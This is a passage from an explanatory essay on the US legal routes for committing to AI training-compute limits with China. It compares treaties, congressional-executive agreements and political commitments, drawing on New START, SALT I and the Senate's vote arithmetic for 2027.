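# Treaty, executive agreement or congressional review: how the United States could commit to AI limits with China

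## The commitment and the legal forms it could take

A US president can usually choose among several legal forms for a promise to another government. The form determines who else in Washington must agree and whether the promise binds the country under international law. It also affects how easily the next president can drop the promise. An administration that negotiated AI limits with China (restrictions on developing or using advanced AI) would face the same choice. Its case would be harder than most because private companies do most of the work that the two governments would be promising to restrict.

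The word "treaty" causes much of the confusion about the forms. International lawyers use it for any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. American constitutional law uses it only for agreements made under Article II, which allows the president to make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present concur. The National Archives guide *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* uses this narrower definition. The North American Free Trade Agreement was therefore a treaty under international law but not under the US Constitution, because both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary majorities.

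The Senate votes on a resolution giving advice and consent to ratification, and the president then ratifies the treaty or declines to, though news reports often say that the Senate "ratifies" treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) includes the resolution's standard wording. American lawyers call this kind of agreement an Article II treaty to distinguish it from the alternatives.

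| Form | Who must consent in the United States | Binding under international law? | Does it change US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Only its self-executing provisions, which courts can apply without a further statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiation | Yes | Yes, as far as the approving statute provides |
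| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Sometimes, within disputed limits |
| Political commitment | The president, or officials acting for him | No | No |
| Review law (a procedure, which Congress can attach to several of these forms) | Congress gets time to object; under the Iran model, an objection must survive a veto | No effect on whether the agreement binds | It delays specified actions during the review |

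An executive agreement is a binding agreement that does not go through the Senate as a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three sources of authority for one: an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II. In its recent reports to Congress, the department cited statutes most often, but it cited Article II alone for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine. The Senate has approved no treaty on AI training that could authorise a further agreement, so the realistic sources for AI limits are a statute and the president's own powers.

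Congress can pass the statute at different stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), it can authorise a class of agreements in advance, approve a finished text afterwards, or let the president negotiate and sign while keeping the final vote for itself. Advance authorisation can come with few conditions or many. The CLOUD Act, for example, allows data-sharing agreements only with countries that meet a detailed list of privacy requirements.

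Depending on its legal form, an agreement with China could oblige the United States to limit AI training without giving any American company a legal duty to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, self-executing treaty provisions have the same rank in US law as federal statutes, while executive agreements may or may not have that rank. Provisions that are not self-executing still create obligations to the other country, but US courts cannot enforce them as domestic law.

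*International Commitments* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes political commitments as having political or moral weight instead of legal force. They do not need congressional approval. The State Department usually justifies them on the grounds that the president represents the nation in foreign affairs and may decide what form diplomacy takes. It gave that reason for a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. The 2026 US–China understandings on AI are also political commitments.

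A review law adds a step to an agreement that the president makes under some other authority. The Congressional Research Service calls the general model "report-and-wait". The executive branch sends Congress the text, and the agreement cannot take effect until a set period has passed. Some of these laws let the agreement go ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, which must pass both houses and then go to the president for signature or veto. Others require a new statute approving the agreement. Congress has also used the model for non-binding instruments, and the best-known case is the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015.

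### From treaties to non-binding instruments

For roughly the Constitution's first hundred years, presidents stayed close to its text and sent every important agreement to the Senate. They made about fifty executive agreements before the Civil War, nearly all of them minor. One of the earliest, made by John Adams's diplomats in 1799, settled a claim by American ship owners against the Netherlands.

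Executive agreements later came to outnumber treaties. By the State Department's count, the United States concluded 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, or almost 17 executive agreements for every treaty. A separate count for 1980 to 2000 found 375 treaties and 2,744 other agreements, or about seven to one, so the ratio depends on the period and on what the researcher includes. Raw numbers also somewhat overstate the importance of executive agreements, since a routine arrangement between two agencies counts for as much as a nuclear arms treaty.

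Treaties have become rarer this century. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999. George W. Bush submitted well over 100 in two terms, and the Senate approved most of them. Barack Obama submitted 38 in eight years, of which the Senate approved 15 while he was in office, and Donald Trump submitted one in his first two years. Executive agreements continued at their earlier rate. The data behind *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of how long the two kinds of agreement last, include 524 executive agreements from Obama's first term.

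Most recently, the United States has shifted away from binding agreements of either sort. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, argue that non-binding instruments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and that many of the most consequential American deals of recent years were non-binding in whole or in large part. For a long time there was no official count to check this against, because the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to report executive agreements to Congress but not non-binding instruments. Congress extended the requirement to significant non-binding instruments in an amendment that took effect in September 2023.

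The most recent figures come from GAO's first audit under the new rules, which found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of them (28 percent) as non-binding, leaving 223 binding agreements.

The true non-binding share is probably higher. GAO left out classified texts and counted only what agencies had sent to the State Department. The statute also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that some legal scholars suspect this exemption excludes a considerable number of instruments. A non-binding AI commitment that the Pentagon negotiated under its own authorities could go unreported for the same reason.

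### A worked example

To compare the legal forms, suppose that the United States and China each promise to cap the computing power used in any single training run, the process that produces an AI model from data. Each also promises to admit inspectors to its large data centres. In return for China's promises, the United States eases its export controls on chips, which restrict sales of the most capable AI processors to Chinese buyers.

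One proposed cap is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training runs above that limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the cap applies to the total over the whole run, regardless of speed.

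The draft's calculations use sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip that year, which together cost about $500,000. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so a company with a large data centre could break the limit in an afternoon. Without inspectors, each government would have to rely on the other's assurance that nobody had done so.

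Under the draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which fall below the ban, could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved them in writing. Developers could keep using models that exceeded the cap before the agreement, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train any of them further.

The ceiling is below what developers were already using to train models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. They defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. The low ceiling matters for the legal question because American companies would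 have to stop something they now do lawfully.

Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a prohibited level of training compute. MIRI's limit is the lowest, another group's is 10²⁵, and two allow training up to 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the MIRI draft as its model. A higher cap would affect fewer companies and meet less resistance in Congress, but it would raise the same questions about who must consent.

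The cap would also change over time. Researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so after two years a run at the cap would match one that had earlier needed about nine times as much. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would therefore let the head of a technical body change the cap immediately in urgent cases. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, approved it. Whoever consented to such an agreement in Washington would be accepting a cap that officials could later change without seeking their consent again.

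The example is narrower than the MIRI draft, which also restricts research and is meant to include nearly every country. The draft has a counterpart to the example's export bargain, a presumption that chip sales between members will be approved as long as the technical body can track the chips.

The draft prohibits each government from training above the cap or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A president can stop the government's own training by ordering federal agencies to comply, but stopping a private company requires legal authority over that company, and inspectors need a right to enter its buildings. The executive branch already administers export controls under existing statutes, so the United States might be able to deliver its side of the chip bargain well before it could enforce its own cap.

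### Two tests

A practical measure of how hard each form is to obtain is the number of votes needed to block it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat an Article II treaty. A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in each house. A president can conclude a sole executive agreement or a political commitment without a vote, though he may still need Congress to provide the money or pass the statutes to carry it out. A review law on the disapproval model puts the burden on opponents, who need majorities in both houses to reject the agreement, and two-thirds of both if the president vetoes their resolution.

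The other test is how hard the form is for a later president to undo. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to care about this, since they would be restraining their own companies in exchange for chips that a new administration might withhold. A political commitment is easy to undo. A government can usually end one immediately, as Hollis notes, and breaking it brings no legal sanction. To leave a binding agreement lawfully, a government normally has to withdraw formally, after whatever notice period the text sets.

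However, a president who withdraws the United States from the agreement does not repeal any statute Congress has passed to cap training runs. American companies would still have to obey such a statute unless Congress wrote it to lapse with the agreement.

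## A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate

An Article II treaty needs more votes than any other form of agreement, and it can fail even if no senator votes against it. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, the president sends it to the Senate, a committee examines it, and the full Senate votes on a resolution of consent. The president then decides whether to ratify. An AI treaty with China could stall at any of these steps.

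### From signature to ratification

The framers of the Constitution seem to have expected the Senate to advise during negotiations as well as consent at the end. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022), presidents have not formally asked for that advice since early in George Washington's administration. Senators therefore usually have no formal say until the text is finished.

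Signing a treaty does not make the United States a party to it, and a president can choose not to seek the Senate's consent to a signed treaty, including one that senators have already blocked. Republican senators blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions, in 1999. Barack Obama announced in 2009 that he would pursue its ratification, but he did not seek the Senate's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

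The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. McBride and Thierer (2025) criticise the convention in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* but mention no step beyond signature. It is unclear whether the administration meant to send it to the Senate or to join by executive agreement. The convention is a poor guide to an agreement on AI limits. It obliges its parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government could argue that its existing laws are enough. The United States could not make that argument about a cap on training runs, because American companies already exceed the lower caps under discussion.

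When a treaty reaches the Senate, it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. Unlike bills, which die at the end of each two-year Congress, treaties stay before the Senate until it disposes of them or agrees to send them back. The Government Publishing Office's volume of Senate precedents records that when the Senate returned batches of old treaties in the mid-twentieth century, some dated from as early as 1910.

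Once the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Senate's calendar, and the majority leader normally decides when to call it up. If the Congress ends before the Senate finishes acting on the treaty, it returns to the committee, which must report it again. Opponents can prolong the debate, and ending debate ordinarily takes 60 votes. A treaty with 67 supporters has enough votes to do that, but the process uses floor time that the majority leader may want for other business.

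The Senate can permanently reject a treaty by voting to postpone it indefinitely, but the Congressional Research Service explains that this motion needs a two-thirds vote, just as approval does. If 60 senators supported an AI treaty and 40 opposed it, neither side would have enough votes, and the treaty would remain pending in the Senate.

If the president ratifies a two-party treaty after the Senate vote, the governments exchange instruments of ratification, which are signed and sealed documents declaring each side's consent. An AI treaty with China would normally take effect only after that exchange.

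### Conditions that China would have to accept or reject

Nearly every Senate vote on a treaty before the final one requires a simple majority. In a full Senate, 51 senators can attach a condition to a treaty that needs 67 votes for approval, so senators who plan to vote against the treaty can help write its conditions.

The condition with the greatest legal effect is a reservation, which changes US obligations under the treaty without changing the text. For example, when the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. In an AI treaty, a reservation could exempt the Pentagon's training runs from the cap or keep Chinese inspectors out of data centres that do classified work.

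An understanding states how the United States interprets a treaty term. The Senate might state that "training run" does not cover later adjustments to a finished model, which would give companies considerable freedom to keep modifying their models. Such an interpretation can influence American courts. In cases under the Convention against Torture, federal judges have applied the Senate's understanding of "torture" even where it departs from the prevailing international interpretation.

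Through other conditions, the Senate has required presidents to certify facts, produce reports or consult particular committees. If an AI treaty allowed officials to change the cap later, as the MIRI draft does, senators could require the president to consult them before the United States agreed to a new figure.

The Senate can also amend the treaty's text. The president must then reopen negotiations and get China to agree to the new wording before he can ratify the treaty. Most amendments the Senate has proposed in the past were to treaties between two countries, because reconvening many governments is harder.

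China would have a say over reservations as well. The rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has not ratified but which the executive branch largely treats as customary law. A government can accept another's reservation or object to it, and a year's silence can count as acceptance. After an objection, the provisions that the reservation concerns ordinarily do not apply, but the rest of the treaty stays in force. But if performance of the whole treaty is essential to its purpose, every party must accept the reservation before it has effect.

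A deal that traded caps on training for chips would probably fall under the stricter rule, because each government makes its promises in return for the other's. China could also simply refuse to exchange instruments of ratification. A Senate reservation on inspections would in practice be a new offer to Beijing, made after the American negotiators had given their concessions. The president could only ratify the treaty with the Senate's conditions or abandon it.

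Conditional consent goes back to 1795, when the Senate approved the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that part of an article on trade with the West Indies be suspended. It seemed peculiar to the United States at the time, but many countries have since adopted it.

### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) shows what an administration may have to give in return for Senate approval of even a modest agreement. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, few people expected a fight when the two presidents signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. American military leaders, allied governments and almost every former Republican secretary of state or defence supported it. Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* notes that the treaty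 added no verification techniques to those of the earlier START treaties and that its wording left the United States free to develop missile defences.

New START was still waiting for a vote when the midterm elections of 2 November gave Republicans control of the House and six more seats in the Senate. Two weeks later Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had led the campaign against the test ban treaty, said he did not think the Senate could finish with New START before the new Congress arrived. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". If the vote had been delayed until January, the treaty would have gone back to committee and needed approval from a Senate with more Republicans.

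The administration made concessions to win the Senate's consent. The Washington Times (2010) reported a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal and the laboratories that maintain it. Obama also wrote a letter supporting all four phases of the planned missile defences for the United States and Europe. To win the last Republican votes, John Kerry, the committee's chairman, accepted two amendments to the resolution of consent. The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support* describes one of them as formally recognising Obama's commitment on missile defence. Johnny Isakson, a Republican who voted for the treaty, said in the Congressional Record (2010) that the amendments protected missile defence and the modernisation of the arsenal, the two points in dispute.

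Obama's concession to Republicans on missile defence carried a risk abroad because it concerned the issue that most worried Russia. Russian leaders had threatened to leave the treaty if the United States pressed ahead with those defences. The U.S. Senate's final text of consent, *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010), included conditions, understandings and declarations. These required the president to consult or report to the Senate in certain circumstances but did not alter the treaty's provisions, and Russia went on to ratify it.

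The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than the 65 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. The Council for Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010) called the margin healthy. Thirteen of the 39 Republicans who voted were in favour, and several of them told the administration of their support only in the last hours. Kyl voted no despite the $85 billion, but said he had not pressed his colleagues to do the same.

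The Senate consented to New START 258 days after it was signed. The delay did little harm because nuclear warheads change slowly, but AI training methods change much faster. At their recent rate of improvement, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the day of signature would take less than half as many by the day of the vote, so a cap on training compute would already be looser than when negotiators agreed to it.

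New START was also easier for senators to accept than AI limits would be. It continued a type of agreement the United States had made for decades, and it restricted weapons the government owned. The example treaty would restrict private companies, bring Chinese inspectors into their buildings and send advanced chips to China.

### The Senate that convenes in January 2027

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats nine more Senate seats. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) puts the Democratic caucus in the next Congress at 56, which leaves 44 Republicans. The 56 include two senators who are not Democrats but caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

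If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. A united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republicans, and united Republicans would need 23 members of the Democratic caucus. Each party has more than the 34 seats needed to defeat a treaty alone.

Eleven of 44 Republicans is a quarter of the party, a smaller share than New START won, but the comparison makes the treaty's chances look better than they are. This Senate will sit until January 2029 under a Republican president, so it would vote on a treaty he had negotiated. He would presumably bring many Republicans with him, but he would need many Democrats to support an achievement of his. He would also depend on Democrats to get the treaty out of committee and onto the floor, because they will control both as the majority party.

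On 23 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, 17 Democratic senators sent Trump a letter. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes it as a call for a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use the most advanced AI models. The senators wanted human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verifying compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can accept verification, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

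No Republican signed. Even if every signatory still had a seat in January and voted for a treaty alongside all 44 Republicans, it would have 61 votes, six short. The signatories also haven't promised to vote for a treaty. "Formal agreement" is not a legal category, and it could describe a binding agreement passed by both houses as well as an Article II treaty. A senator who favours common testing standards may also oppose a cap, or what China wants in return for one. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump in the same weeks to tighten restrictions on China's access to American chips, which the example treaty would loosen.

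Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, went further than the letter. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China, following the model of Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev.

*Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) describes a letter of 18 September in which 29 House Democrats asked the secretaries of state and the Treasury for a sustained dialogue, shared red lines, cooperation against the spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties, and a permanent channel for AI emergencies. None of these aims requires a treaty. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari had circulated a separate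 letter urging Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules. House members do not vote on Article II treaties, so their support would count only if the president chose a form of agreement that went through both chambers.

The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico story, reported that President Trump had just rejected limits on AI development in remarks at the United Nations, arguing that American technological superiority depended on it.

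### The cases against signing

Opponents of AI limits mostly object to binding promises, whatever their legal form. Their arguments matter most for a treaty because they need to persuade only 34 senators to block it.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, advises the government to talk to China but sign nothing. It cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely after the other parties had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a vast weapons programme. The MIRI researchers cite the same naval treaty in favour of their cap. Both readings fit the history, because the signatories scrapped ships before the arrangement collapsed.

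R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it) is a poor measure of what it can do. A cap on training computation partly avoids this objection, since inspectors would measure chip use in large data centres. But better training methods would keep loosening the cap, because developers could build more capable models with the same computation.

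Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat. They argue that the United States enforces treaties at home as law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored the rules. They regard verification as almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with nothing for an inspector to see. That example concerns how people use a finished model, which a cap on training would not regulate. Their other main argument is that a slowdown would favour China, which trails in advanced models and chips. This is harder to answer because a low cap could hold back the leading side more even if China complied.

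Inspectors could track nuclear weapons programmes because the components were scarce, costly or bulky. McBride and Thierer argue that checking an AI agreement would probably require governments to look deep into companies' models, data and code, which neither the companies nor their governments are likely to allow. A cap would require less access than a rule about how models behave, but inspectors would still have to find out what a data centre's chips were doing.

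These critics do not oppose diplomacy. R Street favours crisis channels, which it compares to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the House Democrats requested something similar. The most widely supported part of an AI agreement therefore does not need the Senate's consent.

### Difficulty as a signal

One argument for a treaty is that it is hard to get approved. China cannot see whether an American president means to keep a promise, but it can judge by what he gives up to make it.

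Suppose that winning the Senate's consent requires time, favours and concessions from a president. A president who intends to honour the agreement expects a large benefit over many years, while one who intends to drop it when convenient expects only a small benefit. If the burden of winning consent outweighs the small benefit but not the large one, only the sincere president will seek a treaty, and China can infer from his choice that he is serious. China would learn much less from an agreement that he could sign alone, because an insincere president would also find it worth signing.

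In the Senate that convenes in January 2027, a 67-vote majority must include at least 11 Republicans and at least 23 members of the Democratic caucus. The next president, from either party, would therefore inherit a treaty that some senators in his own party had supported. That might make him slower to withdraw from it, though it would not by itself stop him.

Some evidence suggests that foreign governments care what form an agreement takes. George W. Bush planned to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty, and his administration agreed to one only after Russia insisted. But Russia may have wanted a binding text rather than the information that a Senate vote would provide.

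The reply to the signalling argument is that if *C* is greater than *B*, even a president who fully intends to keep his word will not attempt a treaty. He will sign an executive agreement or make a political commitment, as an insincere president would, so China will learn nothing from the choice. Given the numbers for 2027, with no Republican signature on the senators' letter and a president who rejects limits, *C* looks very high for a strict cap. It may be lower for a modest treaty on testing standards, but that treaty would give China a credible promise of much less.

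The concessions a president makes to win Senate votes can also weaken the treaty. Obama won votes for New START partly by promising missile defences that Russia had threatened to treat as a reason to withdraw. A president seeking votes for AI limits might have to exempt military training runs, which would give China good reason to doubt the value of the cap. If the vote failed, the president would be in a worse position than if he had never sought it. When he then offered China a weaker form of commitment, China would know that at least a third of the senators voting had publicly opposed the limits.

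## An agreement approved by majorities in both houses of Congress

Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary statute, so 34 senators cannot defeat it as they could a treaty. In 1993 the Senate passed the law approving the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by 61 votes to 38, five short of the two-thirds that a treaty would have needed. The president must also win a majority in the House of Representatives.

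### Approval before or after the negotiations

If Congress authorises an agreement in advance, the president can conclude it without another vote. Congress did this for tariffs in 1934, and Franklin Roosevelt's administration then negotiated a series of agreements that lowered them. Some authorisations are very broad. The Congressional Research Service cites the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president supply military aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine".

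Congress would probably attach stricter terms to an agreement with China. In the worked example, it might authorise any agreement that set the same cap for both countries and allowed on-site inspections, provided the president certified that inspectors could detect a breach. It could make the authority expire after a few years and require a new certification whenever the two governments amended the agreement. To deal with a cap that officials can change later, Congress could set a range for the cap and require the president to seek approval for anything outside it.

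The drawback is that members of Congress would vote on terms they had not seen, including how many advanced chips China would get. If they waited for a finished text, they would know the terms, but China would have made its concessions before finding out whether Congress would accept them, much as it would with a treaty.

Congress probably cannot force a reluctant president to negotiate. One federal appeals court held that Congress violated the separation of powers by requiring the secretary of state to seek an international convention on sea turtles. Congress has passed similar requirements since, and presidents have sometimes said they would treat them as optional. An advance authorisation for AI limits would therefore achieve little under a president who opposed them.

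### The fast-track procedure for trade agreements

Since 1974, Congress has handled major trade agreements by combining the two methods in a process known as fast track or trade promotion authority. Congress sets goals and rules in advance, then votes on the finished agreement under a special procedure.

Under the most recent version, the president had to notify Congress before negotiations began, consult members during them, and consult and report again before signing. He then sent Congress the final text, a draft bill to carry it out, and a description of any changes the executive branch planned to make on its own. Both houses had to vote on the bill by a deadline and could not amend it. The bill approved the agreement and made the necessary changes to US law, and the agreement could not take effect unless the bill became law. If the president failed to consult properly, Congress could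 take away the special procedure.

The ban on amendments reassures the other government because Congress must accept or reject the agreement as negotiated. Congress cannot attach conditions, as the Senate can with a treaty.

The deadline and the limit on debate matter most in the Senate. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass there, but Senate rules ordinarily let opponents keep debating until 60 senators vote to stop. A bill with 55 supporters can fail without reaching a final vote. A fast-track statute limits debate, so a simple majority is enough.

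No fast-track law is available for AI limits. The last one covered trade agreements and expired in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). Congress would have to pass a new one, and that bill would need 60 Senate votes to end debate. An administration might still find it easier to win those votes before the agreement was drafted, when senators could write their demands into the negotiating goals and companies did not yet know exactly what they stood to lose.

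The president would not have to use the procedure. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, accepts that Congress can offer a quick vote if the president follows Congress's goals. But the office believes Congress cannot stop a president from giving up the quick vote and negotiating for something else.

### The votes needed

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate if all 100 senators vote | Senators who can block it | Vote in the House |
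|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | 34 | None |
| Ordinary bill approving an agreement | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority | 41 | Simple majority |
| Bill under a fast-track law | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 51, if the vice president supports the bill | Simple majority |

A statute that authorises an agreement in advance has to pass as an ordinary bill.

The difference between the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty and the 60 needed to end debate on a bill could decide the outcome in the Senate that convenes in January 2027. A united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republicans to approve a treaty but only four to end debate on a bill. The hypothetical coalition of all 44 Republicans and the 17 Democrats who signed the September letter would be too small to approve a treaty but could end debate on a bill with one vote to spare.

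The House could cancel out this advantage. If all 435 members vote, a bill needs 218 votes to pass, and the House can amend it unless a fast-track rule forbids amendments. A president who can rely on 67 senators but faces a hostile House would do better with a treaty.

### SALT I, 1972

Congress has approved limits on nuclear weapons in this way. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze much of each side's force of long-range missiles.

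In a letter to Nixon on 10 June, the Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses. It explained that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and time and would apply only until the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a fuller treaty. A 1961 statute already allowed Congress to approve arms limits by legislation.

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each government would use its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The agreement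 would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

The House passed a joint resolution approving the agreement on 18 August by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. The Senate took longer because Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to the unequal numbers. The freeze preserved a Soviet lead of 1,618 to 1,054 in launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The administration replied that the United States was ahead in bombers, overseas bases, technology and missiles with several warheads. In a newspaper article printed in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". The administration showed no sign of accepting his argument until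 after the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreement to the full Senate without reservations.

On 14 September, the Senate voted 76 to 15 to end debate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. Later that day, it adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35, as Voteview records, and passed the resolution by 88 to 2. The House accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 votes to 4, according to Voteview. Nixon signed the resolution five days later, and the agreement took effect on 3 October.

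Accounts of Jackson's amendment differ on how much it required. The Congressional Research Service says it required equal limits in all future arms control agreements. The Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1972 meeting with the Soviet ambassador, includes a milder description from its editors, that the amendment "put Congress on record as favoring the principle of numerical equality". Either way, it influenced the next negotiation. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set the same limit for both countries, a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by 1981. If Congress passed a law approving a first AI agreement with China, it could use that law to state what it wanted from the second.

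Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, called the process a "cooperative venture" with Congress. But the case provides little evidence on whether approval by both houses can succeed for an agreement that would fail as a treaty. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August, also by 88 votes to 2, so the Interim Agreement would almost certainly have passed as a treaty too. The joint resolution also took longer. The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty 69 days after the signing in Moscow, while the Interim Agreement took 127 days to pass both houses and receive Nixon's signature.

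The Senate's rules were also different in 1972, when ending debate took two-thirds of the senators voting. A minority could therefore have blocked the joint resolution with about as many votes as it needed to block a treaty. The Senate adopted the present 60-vote threshold in 1975, which gives a president today more reason to choose approval by both houses than Nixon had.

An AI agreement could copy the Interim Agreement's short term, with a treaty to follow. This might reassure members of Congress who doubted that a cap would still make sense years later. If training methods kept improving at their recent rate, a training run at the cap after five years would match one that required 243 times as much computation when the agreement began. The parties would need to revise a fixed cap long before then.

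Relying on a later treaty is risky, though. Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. By then the Interim Agreement's five-year term had expired, and the two governments were observing its limits only because they had agreed in 1977 to keep doing so while they finished SALT II.

### The Taiwan trade law of 2023

Congress can also use its approval of one agreement to try to control the next. On 1 June 2023 the unofficial offices that handle relations between the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement that Congress had not authorised in advance. Presidents of both parties had been making more such deals. In December 2022 some members of the Senate Finance Committee had written to Joe Biden that presidents interfered with Congress's constitutional authority when they bound the country on broad trade matters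 through agreements they made alone.

Congress responded to the Taiwan agreement by passing a law that approved it and set conditions for any later ones. During future negotiations, the executive branch would have to brief congressional committees and leaders daily, show them the negotiating texts with time for review, and include a congressional advisory group in the American delegation. In return, the president got neither authorisation for any further agreement nor a promise of a quick vote on one.

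Biden signed the law in August 2023 but said in a statement that the executive branch would treat the conditions as non-binding wherever they infringed his constitutional authority to negotiate with a foreign partner. His objection did not affect Congress's approval of the first agreement.

AI limits might well begin with a modest agreement, perhaps on testing or emergency communications, followed later by a cap. Congress could approve the first agreement and demand a role in negotiating the second, but a president could raise Biden's objection. Congress would have more control over a promise that required a new statute, such as a cap on private companies, because the president could not carry it out until Congress passed that statute.

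### Can both houses replace two-thirds of the Senate?

The Constitution describes one way of making treaties and does not mention congressional-executive agreements. Lawyers disagree about interchangeability, the view that such an agreement can do everything an Article II treaty can.

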